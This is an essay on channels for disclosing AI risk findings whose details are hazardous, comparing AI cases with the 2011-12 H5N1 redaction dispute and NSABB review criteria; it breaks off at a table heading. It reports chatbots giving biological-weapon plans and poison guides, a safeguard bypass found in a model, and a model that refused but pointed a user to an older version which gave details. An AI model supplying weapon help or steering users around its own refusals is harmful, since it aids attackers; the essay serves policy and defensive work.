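# Disclosure channels for AI risks whose details are themselves hazardous

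## Why some warnings about AI are dangerous to share

A disclosure channel is the set of people, rules and systems used to receive, check, pass on and act on a warning. Security researchers have long used these channels to report flaws to software companies. Such channels are also needed for AI, because a model may turn out to help people build weapons or break into critical systems. Warnings about AI are harder to handle because the evidence for one can teach a reader how to do the harm.

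Suppose an AI company hires a microbiologist to test a chatbot before release, and the chatbot supplies a missing step towards a biological weapon. The tester wants to warn the company, its competitors and the government, but the only proof is a transcript that contains the step. Sharing the transcript would reveal the step to everyone who reads it, but without it they would have only the tester's word.

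In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, was testing a chatbot for its maker when it laid out a plan for a biological attack and answered questions he had not thought to ask, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the name of the pathogen and other specifics, and a confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot. The company added some safeguards, which he thought insufficient, but the public could not tell whether he was right.

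### What an information hazard is

This kind of problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A chatbot's confident but useless recipe doesn't qualify because it isn't true, though it may take an expert to see that it is useless. A transcript in a company's files is already a hazard if somebody could steal it, because the definition includes information that might spread.

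Bostrom classified these hazards by the form in which information spreads. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. The idea of a fission bomb, for example, could be enough for a capable physicist to work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps imitators, because they no longer have to fear wasting years on a dead end. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone looking for the most effective way to do harm has countless options to search through, and a worried expert can shorten that search by drawing attention to a particular one.

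History gives some support to the attention hazard, though it sounds like the weakest of these. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits its citations at one point, on the grounds that each link to a public hazard makes the dangerous details a little easier to find.

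A transcript is mostly a data hazard. Redaction, which removes the hazardous details from a document but keeps its main finding, deals with that fairly well. It does much less to contain the idea, because the main finding is often that something is possible. Every warning also draws attention, since that is its purpose. Heavy-handed suppression can draw attention too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who spots an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

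How much harm a detail can do depends on what else a would-be attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous when many others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. A detail can therefore be dangerous to repeat even when, as people often point out, it is already on the internet. A chatbot that tells a virologist nothing new might still give an amateur the piece they were missing.

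### What a report contains

An AI risk report can hold five kinds of material:

- the claim, for example that a certain model can help a person of a certain skill do a certain harmful thing
- test scores
- transcripts
- the method by which the testers drew the ability out, which may involve special prompts, extra training or added software tools
- a possible fix

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US government office to collect such reports, would add administrative details such as the model's identifier, the computing power used to train it, and a marking for the report's sensitivity.

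Which of these parts is dangerous varies with the subject. In biology, the claim and the scores are usually safe to publish, and the transcript usually isn't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, makes roughly this distinction in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The paper recommends publishing the research question, the broad field, the headline results and a sample test question with details such as the name of the virus removed. It recommends sharing a fully worked-out attack scenario only with trusted experts. But a headline result that confirms a specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish at all. Fixing the model also helps less in biology than elsewhere. The developer can stop its chatbot from repeating the step, but the step still works for anyone who has read it,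 at least until somebody develops a countermeasure.

A transcript from a cyber attack test may contain a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in. The software's owners can use the transcript to identify what to patch, and the danger largely fades once they have installed the patch. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical developer that discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this, government agencies use the model to find and repair weak points, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. This hopeful scenario depends on the infrastructure's owners finishing their repairs within the year.

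A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many topics. News that a jailbreak exists reveals little, but anyone can paste the input itself into a chat window. The developer needs that exact input to test a fix, so the most hazardous part of the report is also the most useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes a compromise in which member companies privately exchange collections of jailbreaks.

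Methods that speed up AI research can be dangerous to share even if they describe no weapon, because they may reveal how to build a stronger model, or the same model for less money. A thief could use that knowledge without taking any of the original developer's precautions. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would therefore keep a model's architecture, training data and training techniques out of reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with models that companies use in-house, suggests that developers give fuller details to regulators or outside testers, such as the organisation METR, in private reports. It also accepts that developers will decide what to make public until the risks of disclosure are clearer. That's uncomfortable because the hazardous details are very often trade secrets too, so an outsider can't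 tell which reason led a developer to withhold them.

### Who reports, and how a report fails

The developer knows the most because it has the model, the logs and the test results. It can act on a warning without asking anyone, but it also has the most to lose from bad news. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's risk claims, has less at stake but usually sees less of the evidence, and a contract may limit what it can say, as Relman's did. An employee may know things that the public and the evaluators don't, including that managers have set a finding aside, but may lose a career by disclosing them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found no whistleblower protections in the United States in 2024 for AI companies' staff or contracted evaluators, a gap that newer laws partly fill.

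A warning from any of them can fail through silence, leakage or disbelief.

Keeping quiet about a hazardous finding is often the rational choice. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a government centre where companies and intelligence agencies would pool what they know. She points out that some findings about weapons fall under export controls, so a company that shares them risks civil and even criminal penalties that it would avoid by staying silent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds a case in which checking a result is itself a crime, for example because it involves making a controlled substance. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that people may have strong reasons to suppress what they know unless those who report have some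 legal protection.

Developers' own promises don't bind them to much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks to one company's policy on telling governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk. The policy says the company "aims" to share relevant information, which "may" include test results and plans for a fix.

There is at least one reported case of large-scale silence, although it concerns users' behaviour more than a model's abilities. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

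Leakage means that the details reach people who would misuse them. A thief, a careless recipient or a well-meaning finder can cause it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard permanently. Leakage can also happen because finders see no channel they trust. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* observes that some of them then go public too early and show malicious readers where to look.

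Warnings that leave out hazardous details are easy to disbelieve because they look much like unfounded ones. Relman and other scientists spoke to the New York Times, and the others gave the paper more than a dozen chat transcripts. The newspaper showed them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, some of whom found parts of the advice realistic and useful to a skilled attacker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied, as The Star reports, that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. The newspaper's readers could not tell who was right without seeing the material that the scientists wanted to keep from them.

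The same thing happened between a company and a government in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it thought was probably the basis for the order, and it considered the finding minor. Lawfare's account is less favorable to Anthropic. It reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the government, which raised it with Anthropic, and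 that Anthropic dismissed it.

Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker ones could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the alarm was out of proportion. But this is a company's assessment of its own product, and it came after the shutdown. A shared procedure for examining the evidence might have produced the comparison before the order.

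People who doubt a warning can also be right. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until a remedy existed. Lewis and colleagues report that few groups could work on the toxin, so the mistake went undetected until other laboratories received samples and got results that contradicted the claim about the antitoxins.

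### How a model differs from a manuscript

Most experience with hazardous findings comes from biology, where the danger was typically in a scientific paper, such as the two bird flu papers that US government advisers reviewed in 2011 and 2012. A paper is a fixed text that only a few people hold before publication, and a reader of a redacted version must redo difficult laboratory work to recover what is missing.

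Redaction is a weaker protection for an AI transcript than for a paper. If the report names the model and the topic, a reader may be able to recover the missing passage with a few prompts. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against naming a model when the results reveal a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. It is more open to naming a model that is already public, because outside experts can then help fix the weakness.

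However, a developer can still change a hosted model, one that runs on the company's own computers, whereas nobody can take back what readers have learned from a paper. The developer can switch the model off within hours and alter its safeguards in days or weeks. Fable 5 was back on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. So if a finder reports privately and waits, the hazard may shrink before the public hears of it.

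A fix to one version of a model can leave the same information available from another. After Anthropic made Claude refuse to discuss a certain agricultural threat, the New York Times asked Claude about it. Claude declined and suggested switching to an older version, which then gave details. According to the Times article carried by The Star, Anthropic said the suggestion was deliberate because older models are less likely to provide harmful information.

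Waiting for a fix before sharing the details does not work for a model whose weights have been published or stolen. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and no one can recall the copies. A warning can still help people who defend against the harm itself, such as health agencies or companies that make DNA to order, but the details may never become safe to share.

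A transcript is also weaker evidence than a good paper. It proves that the model produced some text, which may be wrong. One scientist asked a Google chatbot for instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. The scientist told the New York Times that the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Finding out how much such an answer would help takes expert work, some of which is also hazardous.

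A channel thus has to do a good deal more than deliver a message. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the practical point that a body able to receive reports may still lack the capacity to act on them. From beginning to end, a report passes through these stages:

1. A finder notices the capability and records the evidence securely.
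2. The finder, with advice, works out which details are hazardous.
3. The finder writes a report that keeps those details apart from the main claim.
4. A designated recipient takes in the report and decides who may see the details.
5. Qualified people check whether the claim is true.
6. The recipient passes the warning to those who can reduce the danger.
7. They act, and tell the finder what they have done.
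8. The finder or the recipient publishes as much as is safe.

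## What happened when biologists were asked to redact their papers

In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked its biosecurity advisers whether two papers about bird flu were safe to publish. The advisers recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. Four months later most of them were still worried about the details but changed their minds, largely because nobody had found a way to get those details to the scientists who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

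The virus was H5N1, a strain of flu that spreads easily among birds. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress. Nearly all the patients had been in close contact with infected poultry. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could.

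The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid two teams to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams used different methods, but each altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

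The result was a warning that something similar could happen in nature, though the experiments did not show how likely that was. Health agencies could use the details to recognise a dangerous strain in wild birds or poultry, but somebody else could use them to make one.

### The first review

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The government sent both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of biologists, lawyers and security experts. The board advises on dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm, but it cannot forbid publication.

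*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* feature reprinted in *Scientific American*, describes how the board reached its decision. On October 12 couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On November 21 the board recommended redaction for the first time in its history. The government announced the decision on December 20.

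Members explained their reasons in a January 2012 statement, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and agreed unanimously that the journals should greatly limit the experimental details. But they wanted the main finding published, because governments could prepare for a pandemic strain only if they knew one was possible.

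Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of redaction at first and feared a slippery slope. After seeing the data, he concluded that the work was too easy to repeat. Another member, the public health researcher Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

The board's chair, Paul Keim, hoped that withholding the details would give vaccine and drug developers a head start, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). The board did not expect the details to stay secret forever, and Keim pointed out that even those of nuclear bombs had leaked. A head start is a more modest goal than secrecy and easier to defend, since a leak after two years would still have left two years for preparation.

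The plan needed the journals' consent. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, had no authority over publishers and had once failed to sway one over a paper that raised security concerns. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response would depend heavily on a written, transparent plan for giving the missing information to all responsible scientists who asked for it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, also wanted researchers to have the full details. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

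The board had also counted on such a plan. According to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), the government had led it to understand that there would be a way to share the details. So the advisers, the government and the journals were all prepared to consider redaction if the details could still be shared, which only the government could arrange.

### Why no access system appeared

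The government had to decide who could read the details. Gottron and Shea list other practical questions, including who would store and control the information, how to vet both current flu researchers and students who would enter the field later, and how to penalize a scientist who repeated a restricted detail at a seminar or built on it in a new paper. The United States already vetted people who handled certain dangerous pathogens, and Gottron and Shea thought a similar system for information might be possible with enough federal investment. But it would have been an American system, and many of the people who needed the details worked in other countries.

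Choosing the countries was politically difficult. Flu surveillance depends on countries with outbreaks sending virus samples abroad, and some of them already felt cheated. In 2007 Indonesia began demanding a contract for each virus it provided. At a workshop held by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council in May 2012, an audience member with experience of the negotiations said donor countries had learned that the WHO was passing their samples to vaccine developers while the countries received nothing in return. After years of talks, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, which tied sharing samples to sharing the benefits.

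Redaction threatened that bargain within its first year. To an Indonesian official, it could look as if rich countries had taken the virus, learned something vital about it and kept it to themselves. An access system that left such countries out would have confirmed that suspicion, but including them all would have meant sending the details to many scattered laboratories and ministries, any of which might leak them.

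Export-control law further complicated redaction, which few people seem to have foreseen. The United States restricts the export of information about certain pathogens but exempts "fundamental research", meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Gottron and Shea explain that research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* makes the broader claim that any information researchers do not openly publish becomes subject to export control, and that they need a licence even to discuss it with people outside the country. Sharing such information with a foreign student in an American laboratory can also count as an export.

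Under the exemption, a journal may publish a method openly, but a scientist who wants to send the same method privately to one health official in Jakarta may need a licence. Redaction was supposed to keep the details within a trusted circle, but it would have brought them under the law and made them harder to share with that circle.

Freedom-of-information law was another obstacle, though the evidence for its importance is thinner. Scientific American reports that Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board in March 2012 that export controls and freedom-of-information laws in other countries made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents that public bodies hold, so a state laboratory that received the restricted details might have had to give them to anyone who asked. Collins's point about these laws comes from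 a press account of a closed meeting, and the board's own report mentions only complex questions, "many of them legal issues".

On February 16 and 17, 2012, the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, and let them read the full and redacted papers under tight security. In a report reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the group concluded that no practical mechanism existed for sharing the redacted details selectively, and that nobody could build one in the very short term. The group also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

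The participants preferred full publication, but first they asked for a plan to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions. In the meantime, flu researchers would continue the voluntary pause they had begun in January on this kind of experiment. The group thought the world might still need a system for restricted access one day.

Most of those present were academic flu researchers, according to Scientific American. People in that field had an interest in open exchange, so their view of the benefits calls for some caution. Their practical conclusion is harder to dismiss, because people who had favoured redaction came to share it. Ken Berns, an NSABB member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

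When the board met again at the end of March, it asked about progress on an access system. Officials replied that they had not yet identified one and were still exploring the idea, as the board recalled in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). Four months is a short time to choose an organisation, vet readers in dozens of countries and deal with several sets of laws. The failure shows that nobody could improvise such a system during a dispute, though someone might have been able to prepare one beforehand.

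### The March reversal

The NIH asked the board to look at the papers again because the researchers had revised them and new information had come up in Geneva. The board met on March 29 and 30 on the NIH campus near Washington, with about 60 officials and administrators looking on. The members spent two hours reading the new versions in silence. Then they heard from both researchers, flu and public health experts, and security officials who gave a classified briefing.

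The revisions explained the benefits of the work and the safety precautions more fully. Fouchier also made clear that his virus, like the natural virus, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died. Early news reports had mistakenly described the altered viruses as both lethal and easily transmissible in ferrets, and some board members had apparently had a similar impression.

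The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The two sides had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings. The majority wrote in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the data "are not immediately enabling", meaning that the papers did not seem to offer a near-term route to a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority called the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" because, in its view, the altered virus did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, which was known to be deadly in people.

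The ferret results gave some support to both readings. The animals infected through the air suggested that the virus had become milder as it became more contagious, while those the researchers had infected directly suggested that it was as deadly as before. Nobody could say how it would behave in humans. David Relman, a board member who would later test the chatbot that planned a biological attack, voted against publication. He told *Nature* that he had seen no data to convince him that the altered viruses were any less virulent. Keim, who would not reveal his own vote, said that even the 12 in favour were uneasy about this.

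The members also disagreed about how useful the details would be. The majority, which had heard new, unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in the field, thought that knowing specific genetic changes could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. It added that existing surveillance was too weak to spot a contagious strain before it spread. If so, the benefit would take time to arrive, but the details could be misused as soon as they were published.

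The majority only partly answered this serious objection in its report. It conceded that scientists needed more research to confirm the benefits. But it gave another reason for publishing, which did not depend on how useful the details were. Redaction carried its own risk, because other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding health information.

The board's options had also changed. In November members could choose redaction as a middle course. By March, Scientific American reports, it had become clear to them that redaction was effectively no longer possible, which left full publication or none. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. The 12 to 6 vote was between two options that many members liked less than controlled access, so it is weak evidence that the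 board had come to think redaction wrong in principle.

The majority still recommended that Fouchier's paper leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly dangerous and transmissible through the air. According to Osterholm, Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript. Osterholm expected that result to come before the board in another paper and cause the same trouble.

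The board listed the classified briefing among the things it had considered but, as Gottron and Shea point out, did not say how much weight it gave to each. Readers of the published arguments on both sides therefore cannot tell how much the briefing mattered, or whether it decided the outcome.

### Complaints about the process

Osterholm made the sharpest criticism in a letter that leaked in April. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his charge that federal officials had planned the March meeting to produce a reversal. Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He thought the presentations were one-sided and designed to favour publication. Relman also felt that the process was unbalanced, and said he had too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed.

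Amy Patterson, the NIH official who managed the board, rejected the charge and answered Osterholm's complaints one at a time, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm had raised the case of a flu strain that returned in 1977 after a 20-year absence, and she replied that the board had considered it because he had presented it at the meeting himself. She also defended the attention the meeting gave to the dangers of redaction, which could make the United States appear to be withholding vital information from the regions most at risk.

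The board's position inside the NIH raised a more lasting problem. The NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board that was judging them, and funded the research of some board members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served since the board began, admitted that the thought of going against his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in voting to publish. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that funded the work, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous".

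Six members voted against the outcome Osterholm believed officials wanted, which suggests that whatever pressure there was could be resisted. But a board that answers to the funder of the research will struggle to convince outsiders that it is neutral, however it votes. The same problem would arise if an AI company ran a dangerous-capability test and also chose the panel that decided how much the public could learn from it.

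The first decision also drew complaints. David Fidler, a professor of international law, said that the United States had funded the research "and then wanted to censor it". Keim insisted that the board was asking for a postponement. He later conceded that almost everyone had hated redaction, including the government, "because they couldn't figure out how to do it".

In November 2012 the board looked back on the dispute and published a four-part test for flu research that might need restricted communication. It acknowledged that its split vote showed how much such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

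### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's new advice on April 20, 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Fouchier's was delayed because the Dutch government had decided that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export.

European Union rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the EU, and the list covers dangerous bird flu viruses of this type. According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, no European government had applied the rules to a scientific manuscript before the Dutch government applied them to Fouchier's. Fouchier at first said he did not need a licence. The penalty for sending the paper without one was up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest, after officials discussed the risks and benefits with foreign scientists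 and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. The government granted the licence on April 27, and the paper appeared in June.

Accounts differ on why the government chose this route. David Heymann, the chairman of Britain's Health Protection Agency, told the workshop in May 2012 that the Dutch had required a licence because the paper was going to be redacted. That can't fully explain it, because the government still insisted on a licence after the NSABB had given up on redaction. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says that many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper, and that export control was the only legal tool they had for judging its risks. On either account, Dutch law was one of several barriers to selective sharing in the winter, and it also delayed full publication in the spring.

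The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. Fouchier's lawyer claimed two exemptions under the EU rules, one for "basic scientific research" and one for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It found that the paper went beyond known methods, as *Science*'s interest in publishing it suggested, and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. It also held that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

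An appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding the question. The court held that Fouchier had suffered no damage, because he had asked for a licence and received one, so the lower court should never have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, said that scientists and lawyers generally assumed a similar paper would still need a licence. It remained unclear whether an email would also need one, or a conference talk like the one in Malta where Fouchier had presented his first results.

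Hersman warns that export controls may punish a company for sharing what it has found, and this case is a precedent that matters to anyone who holds a hazardous finding about AI. The researcher had broken no laboratory rule, and three years of litigation failed to establish what the law required. Enemark also criticises the law for letting the Dutch government only refuse the licence or allow the whole world to read the paper. He proposes a licence for sending the findings to a list of named recipients, which the authorities could have used when they were unsure.

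### Three other cases

The NSABB's first case, in 2005, ended very differently. Two papers dealt with the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed around 50 million people. The government had funded the research and asked the newly formed board for advice. The board recommended full publication, and *Nature* printed one paper and *Science* the other with nothing withheld. Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, argued that the work could help prevent another pandemic and that this benefit far outweighed the risk. An opinion article in the *New York Times* called the published genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction".

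Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, note that the board reached this decision quickly and with little public debate. Keim later regretted that the board had not had more time, since the papers raised many of the same issues as the bird flu studies. A longer debate in 2005 might have led the government to consider restricted access six years before it was needed.

The botulinum report of 2013 withheld a genetic sequence until a remedy existed, which was close to what the NSABB had wanted for bird flu. This redaction was simpler to carry out because the missing item was small and the condition for releasing it was clear. But the secrecy also meant that few groups could check the report's mistaken claim about antitoxins, and the danger that justified it was smaller than the authors had believed.

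In 2018 scientists published a paper describing how they had built horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA, and they included their methods. The worry was that somebody could use a similar approach to recreate smallpox, which no longer exists outside secure laboratories. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* accepts that the horsepox paper gives general guidance to experienced people who might attempt this. It considers the added risk limited, because much of the information was already in print and a methods section describes the path researchers took without spelling out each step.

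Fouchier and his colleagues had made the same argument about their own work, and Enemark's answer to them also applies to horsepox. A scientific paper gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs. But Enemark cites Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programmes, which found that how well people can use acquired knowledge depends heavily on how their organisation works and who manages it. A paper can't transfer the organisation or its management. None of this quantifies the risk, but it suggests that the same publication may help a well-run laboratory far more than an isolated amateur.

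Botulinum is the only one of the four cases in which researchers published a finding but withheld a key detail. It shows the risk of leaving too few people able to check a claim. The 1918 and horsepox papers can't show that openness was safe, because misuse might come many years after publication, and nobody can observe what would have happened if details had been withheld.

### Why the question came so late

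Relman said nobody wanted to discuss these issues "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By the time the board saw the bird flu papers, the experiments were complete, Fouchier had described his publicly, and both manuscripts had been submitted to journals. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought the NIH should never have funded the work, said in Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak.

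There had been earlier chances to raise the question. In 2006 the NIH convened a panel that recommended research into how bird flu might adapt to people. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it considered laboratory safety carefully but the danger of misuse "didn't really surface". A 2004 National Academies report had already listed seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and Keim counted at least two of them in the bird flu work. In 2007 the NSABB advised the government to have researchers and institutions flag such projects at the start, and to prepare ways of communicating sensitive results. Scientists resisted the extra work, and little came of the advice. Gottron and Shea found that the NIH did not realise the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

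Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and van der Bruggen said that Fouchier had used the code when he began the project. His laboratory had upgraded its containment for the experiments. But the rules he had to follow concerned the virus and gave little guidance on what to do with the knowledge the experiments produced.

On March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting, the government published a policy meant to start the review earlier. Federal agencies now had to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. They had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce any risks, which could cover how to publish the results. The NIH soon checked 785 projects and classed 10 as dual-use research of concern, the official term for research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious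 harm. Seven of the 10 involved flu.

These figures suggest that early screening need not be very burdensome, at least with a narrow list, but it has limits. Keim complained that the policy did not require review by people with no stake in the research. Some dangerous results are also hard to foresee. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised by its own success, and he recommended that researchers repeat the assessment during a project.

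AI developers have an advantage here. A company that tests a model for knowledge of biological weapons knows in advance that a positive result would be hazardous, so it can decide before testing who will read the transcripts and under what conditions. The bird flu researchers and their funders could have done the same, since they had set out to learn whether the virus could become contagious.

Early review alone would not have solved the access problem. The 2012 policy let agencies ask researchers to redact papers voluntarily, but it created no way to share what they removed. *Nature*'s editors announced in May that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future. *Science* supported an international system to give access to readers with a need to know. The NSABB recommended publishing the two papers, but in the same report it urged the government to build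 such a system quickly, because it expected findings "in the very near future" that nobody should publish in full.

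## Deciding what a report may say

After the bird flu dispute, the NSABB tried to describe in general terms which findings need special handling, so that reviewers would not have to argue each case from scratch. It used a broad test to identify research that somebody could misuse, and a narrower one to identify the small part of that research whose details may be too dangerous to publish. The board wrote both tests for biology, but a reviewer can adapt them to a report about an AI model.

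The broad test is the criterion for dual-use research of concern (DURC). The NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) counts research as DURC if, on current understanding, it can reasonably be expected to provide something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies).

The word "directly" excludes most discoveries in biology. Almost any of them might eventually help somebody do harm, but most would need a lot more research first. Under a 2024 US government policy, the test was whether someone could misapply the result "with no, or only minor, modification", according to a National Academies workshop report. An executive order rescinded that policy in May 2025, but the test is still useful for judging a finding.

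A finding that meets the criterion needn't stay secret. The board stressed that scientists can responsibly communicate most research of this kind. The criterion is even less selective for AI, because almost any positive result from a test for weapons knowledge would meet it.

### The four attributes

The narrower test looks for four attributes, which the board wrote with flu research in mind:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals, for example because it spreads more easily.
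- The harm could happen immediately or in the near future.
- Countermeasures such as vaccines do not exist, work poorly or are in short supply.
- Misuse would take little or no further information, and only skills, equipment and materials that are easy to get.

A finding doesn't need all four attributes to justify some restriction. The board thought one attribute could be decisive, so if the possible harm were great enough, it would matter less whether the danger was near or misuse was easy. When only some of the attributes apply, the reviewer can restrict less.

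The board also published the decision tool it had used on the bird flu papers. Reviewers assess the risks first, then pause before considering the benefits. If the research combines severe harm to large populations with all the other attributes, the tool rules out communicating it at all, whatever the benefits. The board expected this to be very rare. Otherwise, reviewers ask who would benefit and how soon, then choose how to publish.

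None of this gives reviewers anything to measure, so they have to judge what counts as "substantial" and "near-term". After its own 12–6 vote, the board acknowledged that such assessments are subjective, and it expected people to disagree about how easily someone could misuse a result. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked biosecurity experts how to manage hazardous information, the 11 responses it published in *Anonymous answers* ranged from sharing more widely to publishing only when absolutely necessary.

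The attributes can still make a disagreement more productive. Two reviewers who reach opposite conclusions can find out whether they disagree about the skill an attacker would need or about the quality of the vaccines, and then ask an expert on that point.

### Asking the same questions about an AI model

Each attribute has a fairly natural counterpart in an AI report.

| Attribute | Questions about an AI report |
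|---|---|
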